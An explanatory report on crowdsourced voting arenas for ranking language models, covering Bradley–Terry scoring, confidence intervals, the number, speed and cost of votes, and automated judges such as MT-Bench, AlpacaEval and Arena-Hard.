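# Crowdsourced voting arenas for language models: what votes cost, how long they take, and whether automated judges can stand in for them

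## How an arena turns votes into a ranking

A voting arena is a public website that ranks language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes. Each comparison is called a battle. The site's operators use many thousands of battles to estimate a score for each model, then rank the models by score on a leaderboard.

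Arenas exist because much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. The older way to compare models is a fixed list of questions with known answers, which is cheap and repeatable. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, object that such questions are not open-ended, that they can leak into later models' training data, and that for many complex tasks nobody can establish a correct answer. They have voters compare answers rather than score them out of ten, because thousands of strangers would never apply the same scale.

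The main arena began at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, launched it in May 2023 with a post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that ranked nine models on the first week's 4,700 votes. In April 2025 the researchers turned the project into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). It dropped the "LM" from its name in January 2026. *$100M in eight months*, by its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors by the end of June 2026. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), published the same day, gave a much lower figure of more than 10 million evaluations, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. The platform also ranks systems that make images, video and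 software. On 22 November 2026 its text leaderboard alone covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes, by Arena's own count (2026).

### One battle

Visitors write their own prompts. They can ask for a bug fix, a sonnet or tax advice, in any language, and both models' answers appear side by side. The visitor can then vote for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same two models before voting, but few do. In the data that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single exchange. Voters are unpaid, and Arena tells them they need not vote when unsure.

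Arena shows the models' names only after the vote and then draws a new pair, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Anonymity prevents a model from winning votes on a famous name alone. People can also choose two models to compare by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes don't count toward the leaderboard. Even in anonymous battles, a model can reveal its identity by mentioning its maker, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations containing names such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

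The arena chooses the two models for each battle at random, but some models are more likely to be chosen than others. Arena's rules of April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require every battle to include at least one publicly available model and at least a fifth of battles to pair two public models. The remaining places can go to unreleased models, which developers test under code names. New and leading models may appear more often than others. To keep this from distorting the scores, the operators weight the votes. In the version that Chiang and colleagues describe, a vote counts half as much if the site shows that pair twice as often.

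### From votes to scores

The obvious summary, the share of battles each model has won, misleads when models face different opponents. A model that has met mostly weak rivals will look strong. The arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns wins and losses into one strength per competitor. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, both positive numbers, the probability that A beats B is

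p = a / (a + b)

If model A has a strength of 4 and model B has a strength of 3, A should win four of every seven battles, or about 57%. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 40 and 30 give the same prediction.

The Arena score is this strength on a scale that chess players would recognise. The operators take the base-10 logarithm of each strength, multiply it by 400 and add 1,000. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the rescaling "purely cosmetic", as it leaves every prediction unchanged. It does turn ratios into differences. If D is A's score minus B's, then b/a equals 10^(−D/400), and the formula becomes

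p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Score gap D | Expected share of battles for the higher-scoring model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 200 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. The differences at the top are smaller than the ranks suggest. On the November 2026 text leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520, so Carbon should win 51 of 100 battles between them. The fifteenth model had 1,493 points, and Carbon should win about 55 of 100 battles against it.

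A computer finds the scores by fitting all battles at once. For any set of scores, the formula gives a probability for the result of each battle, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole record. The computer starts with a guess and adjusts the scores until this product is as large as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood. Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* shows that this amounts to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. If we ignore the weights, the total wins that the fitted scores predict for a model across all its battles equal the wins it actually got.

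Fitting all the scores jointly lets the operators compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, then A leads C by 100 and should win 64% of their battles. The statistical model's main assumption is that these gaps add up. One score per competitor cannot represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also cannot represent a model that is excellent at code and poor at verse, except as an average over whatever people asked.

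Ties need a convention because the Bradley–Terry formula covers only wins and losses. In a December 2023 update post, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS chose to count a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. Clayton's code gives "both are bad" the same value as "tie", so a tie between two useless answers affects the scores in the same way as a tie between two superb ones. Ties made up over a third of the arena votes studied in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), which also tries models in which a tie has its own probability.

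Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls their scores closer together. Suppose A wins 40 battles against B, loses 30 and ties 30. With ties counted as half-wins, A gets 55% of the points and leads by 35 in score. Without the ties, A has won 40 of 70 battles and leads by 50. On the real board, when Arena leaves ties out, the leading models lose about a quarter of their votes, and the score gap between the first model and another Google model near tenth place grows from 29 to 36. Under the usual convention, the percentages in the table are therefore expected shares of the points, with ties counted as half-wins, not the chances of an outright win.

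The arena used Elo, the chess rating system, at its launch, so older accounts call its scores Elo ratings. Elo uses the same win-probability formula as Bradley–Terry but updates both players' ratings after each game, with larger changes for more surprising results. Recent games count for more, which suits a chess player who improves with practice. LMSYS found that its Elo ratings varied considerably and switched to a Bradley–Terry fit, which ignores the order of battles. It gave two reasons for the switch, that it had the complete record of battles and that most language models do not change between battles.

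That second reason has exceptions, since a company can change the model behind its online service without notice. Until the switch, LMSYS had pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When LMSYS separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. LMSYS could not tell at first whether users really preferred the March version, because the mix of users might have changed between the two periods and that version had never been compared with models added after its retirement. To find out, LMSYS put it back on the site, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

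The fit can also correct for known distortions in the votes. An analyst adds a term to the formula for some feature of the battle, and the computer estimates its effect along with the scores. Style control uses such terms to hold the length and formatting of answers constant. Arena made a similar correction in May 2026, after it had begun turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. The 12 May entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now counts these votes, with an added term for each bias.

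### Confidence intervals and shared ranks

A score is an estimate based on the votes collected so far, and another week's visitors would have produced slightly different scores. The confidence interval around a score is the range of values compatible with those votes, and it narrows as more votes come in.

One way to compute a confidence interval is the bootstrap, and Clayton describes how the arena used it. The computer draws battles at random from the record, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has a new record of the same size in which some battles appear twice and others not at all. It then fits the scores again. After 100 such rounds, the spread of a model's scores shows how much chance in the votes could have moved its score. The arena's current code, which LMArena published in December 2025, computes intervals from a formula instead and is much faster. The usual level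 is 95%, meaning that if one repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true score. Chiang and colleagues chose a type of interval that stays valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry assumptions fail. None of these intervals accounts for a bias that voters share.

An earlier snapshot of the text leaderboard from Arena gives an idea of the sizes:

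| Position | Developer | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |

The first model's true score could lie anywhere from 1,516 to 1,536, and the second's from 1,517 to 1,527, so it is unclear from the votes which is better. The arena therefore used to let models with close scores share a rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could be first at once.

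Since November 2025, Arena has given each model its own rank, based only on score, and listed a "rank spread" beside it, shown in the last column of the table. The spread runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best follows the old rule. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of this model's interval. The bottom of the leader's interval is 1,516, and two other models' intervals extend above that, so the leader's worst possible rank is third. Arena calls two models tied if their spreads overlap, which is a generous definition. The first and fourth models count as tied because both spreads include third place, even though the top of the fourth model's interval, 1,513, is below the bottom of the leader's.

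Scores are even closer together further down the leaderboard. The model in 50th place has more than 64,000 votes and an interval of only ± 4 points, yet it could rank anywhere from 29th to 61st. More votes would narrow that range, but each one needs a person willing to read two answers. Arena doesn't list a model until it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually waits for more.

### Predicted votes

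The Bradley–Terry fit requires only a list of model pairs and the result of each. It works the same whether a person or a program picked the winners, so anyone who can predict votes can produce a leaderboard without voters. An automated procedure for predicting votes is called a proxy, and there are two main kinds.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that is given a prompt and two answers and instructed to pick the better one. It needs no special training. Before opening the arena, LMSYS had used GPT-4 in a similar role to evaluate its own chatbot, Vicuna.

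A reward model is a language model trained on past human votes to give any single answer a numerical score. The answer with the higher score is the predicted winner. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Arena has ranked models this way since 30 July 2026 under the name AutoEvals, using reward models built on millions of its users' preferences.

Either kind of automated judge can return thousands of verdicts on the day a model is released, or earlier, on each partly trained version that no voter has seen. It is less clear when those verdicts can be trusted in place of human votes. A judge that often disagrees with individual voters may still rank the models correctly if its errors cancel out, while one that nearly always agrees with them can get the order wrong if its few errors all favour the same model.

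## How many votes a rating needs, how long they take and what they cost

The number of votes an arena needs depends on how close together its models are. About a hundred votes are enough to separate two models 100 rating points apart, while two models 5 points apart need tens of thousands. Voting is slow and expensive mostly because the leading models are now only a few points apart.

### The vote count

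If models A and B face only each other and ties don't count, the share of battles A wins after n votes will differ by chance from its long-run share, p. The typical size of this difference is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). For models of similar strength, it is very close to 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points with 100 votes.

An analyst who sees A ahead wants to rule out luck. The usual convention, the 5% level, requires A's observed share to lie at least 1.96 standard errors above one half. Two equal models would produce a lead that large, in either direction, only 5 times in 100. The rule protects against naming a winner between equals, but it can easily miss a real winner. If p itself lay exactly 1.96 standard errors above one half, bad luck would put the observed share below the line half the time. For A to clear the line 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, p must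 lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all:

p − 0.5 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives

n = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 in this formula is 1.4 squared, and only by coincidence does it match the 1.96 used for the 5% significance level. For a 50-point gap, p is 0.571 and n is about 380. For a 10-point gap, p is 0.514 and n is about 9,500.

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many votes. Near an even match, each point of score moves the expected share by about a seventh of a percentage point, so halving the gap also halves the lead over 50%. The error from chance must then be halved too, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, which is why the formula squares the lead.

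On a real arena, A and B seldom meet. Each battles other models, and the operators then compare the two scores. Each score has its own sampling error, and the variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up. With n votes for each model, the gap between the scores therefore has twice the variance that n direct battles would have given. Matching the precision of n direct battles takes 2n votes per model, or 4n in total, even if the operators already know the strength of the other models well.

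| Score gap | Decisive votes, head to head | Decisive votes for each model, against a field |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 100 | 200 |
| 50 points | 380 | 760 |
| 20 points | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 10 points | 9,500 | 19,000 |
| 5 points | 38,000 | 76,000 |
| 1 point | 950,000 | 1,900,000 |

The same arithmetic predicts the width of a confidence interval. A model with N votes against evenly matched opponents should have a 95% interval of roughly ± 680/√N points. Published intervals come close to this. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a third-party copy of the text leaderboard, showed ± 6 points for a model with about 12,000 votes, where the formula gives 6.2. In a small category that AITNTNews (2026) copied, a model with about 1,000 votes had ± 19 and one with 231 votes had ± 40, slightly narrower than the formula's 22 and 45. Ties probably explain the difference, since they count as half-wins and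 so vary less than wins and losses. But ties also narrow the score gaps, so they don't make two models easier to tell apart.

At high vote counts, the formula gives intervals that are too narrow. It gives ± 2.7 points for a model with 64,000 votes, while Arena's own interval for such a model was ± 4. One reason is how Arena weights battles. When Arena revised its weights in July 2025, it warned that the change widened the intervals and would produce more ties in rank.

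The table also counts only decisive, usable votes. About a quarter of the leading models' votes are ties, so collecting 19,000 decisive votes takes about 25,000 votes in all. Arena also discards some votes before fitting the ratings. In July 2025 its filter for repeated prompts removed around 10% of submitted votes, and its filter for users who tried to find out a model's identity removed just under 4%. Since September 2025 it has also dropped votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

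Few models have enough votes to settle their exact rank. Confirming the 7-point lead at the top of Arena's November 2026 text leaderboard would take about 39,000 decisive votes for each of the two models. The top fifteen models were within 34 points of each other, with an average gap of 2.4 points between neighbours. In the software and IT category, the same two leaders were one point apart, a difference too small for a user to notice. Nearly a million people would have to compare the two directly to establish their order with confidence.

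### How fast the votes arrive

How quickly a model collects votes depends on the site's traffic and the number of models sharing it. If people cast V votes a day and M models share them evenly, each model appears in 2V/M battles a day, because every battle involves two models. LMSYS's 2024 Chatbot Arena paper reported 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day and about 50 models. At 1,500 votes a day, each model would have appeared in 60 battles a day, reaching 1,000 votes in 17 days and 19,000 in more than ten months.

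New models got more than an even share of the votes. In November 2023 LMSYS added nine models, the most it had added in one month until then, and collected about 25,000 votes for them. That is around 2,800 votes per model, which gives each rating an interval of about ±13 points.

Traffic has grown a lot since then, but the current rate for text can only be estimated roughly. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* counted 50 million votes of all kinds between May 2025 and January 2026. Angelopoulos gave an all-time total of 82 million at the end of June, which implies about 5 million votes a month between January and June. The text leaderboard has 9.2 million votes, about a ninth of the all-time total, and if text still gets that share, it receives some 18,000 votes a day. Each vote compares two models, so if 100 models share the votes evenly, a new model gets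 its first 1,000 in about three days. Reaching 19,000 takes seven weeks, or nearly ten if a quarter of the votes are ties. The number of models sharing the traffic is a guess, so these times could easily be off by a factor of two.

Arena also gets more votes from the same visitors by turning some one-model chats into battles, which "meaningfully increases daily vote volume", according to its changelog. Every vote from these battles is decisive, because Arena leaves out battles in which the user skips the vote when it fits the ratings.

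A rating for one kind of task takes longer because only some prompts are of that kind. The software and IT category has about a third of the text votes, so a rating there takes about three times as long to reach the same precision. Arena's Expert category, which covers the most demanding prompts, has only 5.5% of the total. A model with 20,000 votes overall would have around 1,100 in that category and an interval of about ±20 points. Arena reports that expert prompts produce wider gaps between models, which take fewer votes to detect, but the gaps would have to be more than four times as wide to make up for having only 5.5% of the votes.

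### Uneven shares and adaptive sampling

Models don't get equal traffic. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million battles and found that models from OpenAI or Google made up as much as 34% of a day's sampling. That was ten times the highest rate for models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. A model sampled a tenth as often takes ten times as long to reach a confidence interval of the same width. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its commercial rivals.

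In its reply, Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It disputed the finding that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about how to define "open". Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the trained weights, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena defended the tenfold difference in peak sampling, a separate issue, as a policy.

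The operators could also use adaptive sampling, which means choosing battles by how much information they would add. The hundredth vote on a pair of models adds much more information than the ten-thousandth. LMSYS proposed a rule that shows each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval around its win rate. If two pairs are equally unpredictable, the rule shows a pair with 100 votes about eight times as often as one with 400. It also favours evenly matched pairs, whose results vary most.

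The researchers tested the rule in a simulation. They fitted scores to 213,576 real votes, treated those scores as the truth, and generated artificial votes from them. To estimate the full table of pairwise win rates to a set precision, random sampling needed 6,800 votes and adaptive sampling needed 4,400, or 35% fewer. To estimate the scores, random sampling needed 17,200 votes and adaptive sampling needed 16,400, or just under 5% fewer.

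A leaderboard reports scores, so only the smaller saving matters for waiting times. It is probably small because a score draws on all of a model's battles, so having few votes on one pair has little effect. Singh and colleagues concluded that Arena didn't seem to be using the rule in practice, and urged it to start. That might make the sampling fairer to models that get few battles, but on these figures it would hardly shorten the wait for a typical score.

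### From release to listing

The arena's rule for listing a model was deliberately loose at first and gave no number of votes. In July 2023, LMSYS (2023) said that Llama 2 and Claude 2, which it had just added to the site, would join the leaderboard "after we get enough votes". Its May 2024 policy was to collect votes "until the model's rating stabilizes". In 2025 Arena disclosed that, for models it had tested before release, it announced scores once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Arena's present policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is to collect "at least 1,000; typically more" votes before listing any model.

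With 1,000 decisive votes, the interval is about ± 22 points. A new model at that threshold would have an 80% chance of being clearly distinguished only from models at least 31 points away, even if those models' scores were known exactly. That is almost the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. The threshold is therefore enough to place a model in the right part of the leaderboard, but not to rank it among its closest competitors.

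Nobody seems to have published a systematic measurement of the delay between release and listing. In April 2026 Arena released the full history of its leaderboards as a dataset, with the date of every update, but the announcement gives no figure for the delay. The changelog allows a rough estimate, since some developers include a date in model version names. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the date below is the date of a post about the model by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

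| Model | Approximate release | Listed on the text leaderboard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 23 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 2 October 2025 | 3 days |
| GPT-5.2 chat version | 10 February 2026 | 21 February 2026 | 11 days |
| Grok 4.20 beta | 9 March 2026 | 16 March 2026 | 7 days |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 15 days |

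A week or two seems normal for a text score when testing starts at release, but these five models are far from a random sample, and the date in a model's name may come before its release. Some delays were much longer. Arena listed an experimental Amazon model 45 days after its January 2026 date, though it may not have started testing the model straight away. The delays also include any time Arena took to add the model and publish the result, so they are longer than the voting.

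Models can take longer to appear on other leaderboards. Arena listed GPT-6 Astra for web development on 5 September 2026 and for text on 11 September, but not for web search until 13 October. Claude Fable 5.2 reached the text leaderboard ten days after the web development one, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which copies Arena's announcements.

A developer can avoid this delay by putting a model on Arena under a code name before its release. Arena can then publish a score from those votes once the model is released. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Arena listed it on the text leaderboard the same day. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores "preliminary" until enough votes come in after the release.

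A developer can also offer a model on Arena shortly before its general release and still get a score at launch. The developer must publicly promise to make the model generally available within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If the public version turns out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard and evaluates it again.

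A model can therefore have a score from human votes on the day it is released, and for large developers this is fairly common. The score takes just as many votes, but they are collected before release, so the developer has to finish the model early enough for people to vote on it. Outsiders who want to compare a model that nobody submitted in advance still have to wait. Private testing also lets a developer try many variants and release the one with the best score, which can inflate the result.

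### What a vote costs

Each battle requires two answers, and the computing for both costs money. Arena lists a median cost per task for many models. Among the fifteen leading text models in November 2026, that cost ranged from 1 to 46 cents and averaged about 10 cents. At that average, 1,000 battles between leading models would cost around $200.

A vote costs more than a battle, because many people read the answers and leave without voting. In 2025 LMArena reported more than 3 million votes from "tens of millions" of battles, so there were probably at least six battles for every vote. If that ratio still holds, the answers needed to get 1,000 votes among leading models cost about $1,200, and those needed to get the 25,000 votes that resolve a 10-point gap for one new model cost about $30,000. These estimates use list prices, but Arena may pay less, and many battles involve cheaper models.

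Voters get the models' answers in return for their votes. LMSYS offered more than 50 models free of charge to attract people to its site, and a visitor who wanted help with an essay received two attempts at it. Yupp, a rival that opened in June 2025, paid voters in credits that they could exchange for money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). It closed in March 2026. No large arena has yet shown that paying voters works, though Yupp may have closed for other reasons.

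Hired annotators cost much more. When LMSYS asked graduate students to judge 160 arena battles and check the facts in the answers, each battle took them three to five minutes on average. At that pace, 1,000 judgments take 50 to 83 hours. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, they cost $1,250 to $2,100, not counting the cost of the answers. The 9,500 direct votes needed for a 10-point gap would take one person three to five months of full-time work.

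Data for training has cost even more. In July 2023 LMSYS cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preferences for its Llama 2 models. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for them, so the estimate works out to nearly $6,000 per 1,000 comparisons. Wages and the difficulty of the work have changed since then.

An LLM judge is far cheaper. In the arena's early data, an average prompt and two average answers came to about 630 tokens, the short pieces of text that developers charge for, so a judge would read about 630,000 tokens to make a thousand judgments. On Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, the leading models cost $3 to $40 per million tokens, so those judgments would cost about $2 to $25. Current answers are longer, and a judge that reasons before deciding adds tokens of its own, but ten times as many tokens would still cost only about $20 to $250.

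| For 1,000 judgments | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Paid comparisons for Llama 2 | $6,000 | Estimate cited in 2023 |
| Careful annotators | $1,250–2,100 | 3–5 minutes each at $25 an hour |
| Arena voters | $1,200 | Answers at 2026 list prices, six battles per vote |
| LLM judge | $2–25 | Reading 2024-length answers at 2026 list prices |

Only the row for arena voters includes the cost of generating answers. An automated judge needs answers too, but it gives a verdict on every pair, so each verdict requires one pair of answers instead of six. It can also compare a new model's answers with ones already on file. Only the new model then has to write 1,000 answers, which costs around $100 for a typical leading model and is likely to cost more than the judging. Automated judging therefore saves less money than the price of a verdict suggests. Its greater advantage is speed. Arena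 promises automated rankings in under an hour instead of days.

### Who pays

In 2024 the arena relied on donated money, cloud computing and model access, which LMSYS described as having "no strings attached". The company that took over the project has since raised $250 million from investors, including $150 million in January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company would use part of the January money to cover the platform's operating costs.

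In September 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, with detailed analysis, samples of the votes and contractual deadlines for the results. By June 2026 this business was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, though Constantin notes that customers pay by use, so the revenue may not recur. At my rough figure of 5 million votes a month, that would be about $1.70 of revenue per vote.

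 Customers are also buying analysis, so this is not what a vote costs, but it comfortably exceeds the estimated price of the answers.

Design Arena's free public site serves a similar purpose to Arena's, although Constantin wrote in June that Arena had no direct competitor left after Yupp closed. The research firm Sacra estimates that Design Arena was earning $60 million a year by July 2026, mostly from leading AI developers that pay for private evaluations, preference data and scores on launch day. On both sites, the companies that make the models pay for much of the voting. When LMArena began selling evaluations, it promised to test all models by the same method, regardless of who was paying.

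### The pace of releases

New models are added faster than voters can rank them precisely. Arena's changelog records 31 additions to the text leaderboard between July and September 2026, or one every three days. Some were the same model at different settings, but each needed its own votes. Resolving 10-point gaps for all 31 would take about 590,000 decisive votes, nearly half of what text battles would produce in three months at the rate estimated above. Resolving 5-point gaps would take about twice that three-month total.

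By May 2024 the operators had rated more than 90 models with 800,000 votes. They wrote in their policy that it was "not feasible to add every possible model", citing the cost and the time it might take to collect enough votes for each one. They chose models by how much interest the community seemed to have in them, a process they called "rather ad-hoc".

The arena also needs votes for unreleased models. By spring 2025 it had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 of public ones. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

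Developers also save many checkpoints, which are copies of a model at successive stages of training, and want to know whether each is better than the last. This comparison takes especially many votes on Arena because the site never pairs two unreleased models in a battle. The developer has to rate each checkpoint against the field, which takes 19,000 decisive votes per checkpoint to detect a 10-point difference. A hundred checkpoints would need 1.9 million, more than all the text votes the site would collect in three months at the estimated rate. Even a rough score from 1,000 votes would take days to arrive, and training would have continued past that checkpoint by then.

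## Fixed prompt sets scored by a language model

A developer who cannot wait for voters can have an LLM judge evaluate a new model on a fixed list of prompts. The new model answers each prompt once, and the judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer and picks the better one. The baseline is the same for every model tested. The new model's score is its win rate, the share of these comparisons it wins. Resampling the comparisons gives a confidence interval, as it does with votes.

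LLM judges often favor the answer in one position. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 60% of comparisons between equally good ones. A model whose answer always came first would score 60% against an equal baseline. If every pair is judged in both orders, the model scores 60% in one order and 40% in the other, which averages to the correct 50%. This doubles the cost of judging. Randomizing the order is cheaper and also cancels the bias on average, but one model may come first more often by chance.

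### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. In the benchmark's simplest form, GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline. The paper that introduced it, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported that strong language models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

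MT-Bench was too coarse to rank good models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 20 leading models, and only 43 of the 190 possible pairs had confidence intervals that did not overlap.

AlpacaEval, which came out the same year, uses comparisons instead of grades. It has 805 instructions, typical of what people asked Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford University. By 2024 GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. The judge gives a probability instead of a verdict, so an answer given a 70% chance of being better counts as 0.7 of a win. The answers appear in random order. A later version separated 158 of the same 190 pairs and, like MT-Bench, cost about $10 per model. Part of the improvement probably comes from having five times as many prompts.

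AlpacaEval's main weakness was that its judge tended to score longer answers higher. Its designers had not corrected for this because the people in their data also preferred longer answers, but models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably would not have worked on people. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers beat the ordinary ones 22.9% of the time, and the detailed answers beat them 64.3% of the time.

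### What length control removes

Their remedy is a regression that splits each verdict into three parts. It predicts the probability that the model's answer beats the baseline's as

p = σ(a + c · tanh(L/s) + d · g)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The first term, a, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second term, L is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the typical size of that difference, and c is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. Because tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The third term adjusts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline, where g is the difficulty and d is the model's sensitivity to it.

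After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set L to zero, which removes the middle term. The length-controlled win rate is the average of σ(a + d · g) over the 805 instructions. It estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

A model that is exactly as good as the baseline, with a and d both zero and c equal to 1, wins 68% of the time if its answers are longer by the typical amount s, and 72% if they are longer by 2s. With the length term removed, it wins 50% in both cases.

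The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places, while an open model with unusually long answers fell eight.

Length control made a new kind of cheating possible. A developer could cut all answers to a few characters except those clearly better than the baseline's. The losing answers would then all be short, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps c small unless the data clearly support a larger value, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

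However, users see answers of different lengths. When a longer answer wins because it covers a case the shorter one missed, the regression may treat some of that advantage as an effect of length and remove it.

### How Arena-Hard picks its prompts

AlpacaEval's instructions are fairly simple. In April 2024, LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, usually shortened to Arena-Hard. A program called BenchBuilder selects Arena-Hard's prompts from those users submit to the arena.

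BenchBuilder starts with 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. It drops duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and anything not in English. An embedding model then turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts on similar subjects, and a clustering program uses these lists to sort the prompts into about 4,000 topics. Finally, GPT-4 Turbo counts how many of seven criteria each prompt meets.

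| Criterion | What the prompt must do | Share of arena prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Ask for a well-defined output | 57% |
| Domain knowledge | Test knowledge of a particular field | 63% |
| Complexity | Have several parts or levels | 35% |
| Problem-solving | Require analysis and a worked-out solution | 35% |
| Creativity | Call for a creative approach | 26% |
| Technical accuracy | Require a precise, correct answer | 39% |
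| Real-world application | Relate to practical use | 88% |

The shares come from labels that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave to 75,000 arena prompts. By those labels, the average prompt meets about 3.4 of the seven criteria. The greeting "Yo, what up my brother" meets none, a question about who was US president in 1975 meets four, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video meets all seven.

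BenchBuilder discards every prompt that meets fewer than six criteria, and every topic whose prompts average fewer than five. (The April post gave a stricter cut-off for topics, an average of six.) It then picks 250 of the more than 500 remaining topics at random and takes two prompts from each, for a total of 500 prompts.

The criteria describe what a prompt requires, not whether models fail at it. An exercise about the speed of an accelerating aeroplane meets six of them, although a school physics student could solve it. Li and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 200 prompts against the majority label from three other models, and the two matched 85.6% of the time. That suggests language models apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the labels.

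Li and colleagues estimate that building the set cost about $500, for 200,000 prompts of 250 tokens each at $10 per million tokens. This estimate leaves out the instructions GPT-4 Turbo read with each prompt and the explanations it wrote, so the real cost was probably higher. At the same token count, the open model Llama 3 70B would have cost $45. Writing questions by hand is far more expensive. GPQA, a set of about 500 difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts, cost more than $120,000.

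### From judgments to a score

Arena-Hard's original baseline is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and its original judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge must first write its own answer to the prompt, then compare both models' answers with it and point out any mistakes. It also considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, and whether anything important is missing. It then chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, so the 500 prompts produce 1,000 judgments per model.

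A strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win, and a tie as half a win for each side. Strong losses can therefore outweigh more frequent slight wins. Suppose a model's 1,000 judgments are 100 strong wins, 350 slight wins, 150 ties, 250 slight losses and 150 strong losses. The model won more often than it lost and would score 52.5% with equal weights, but it scores 48.3% when strong preferences count triple.

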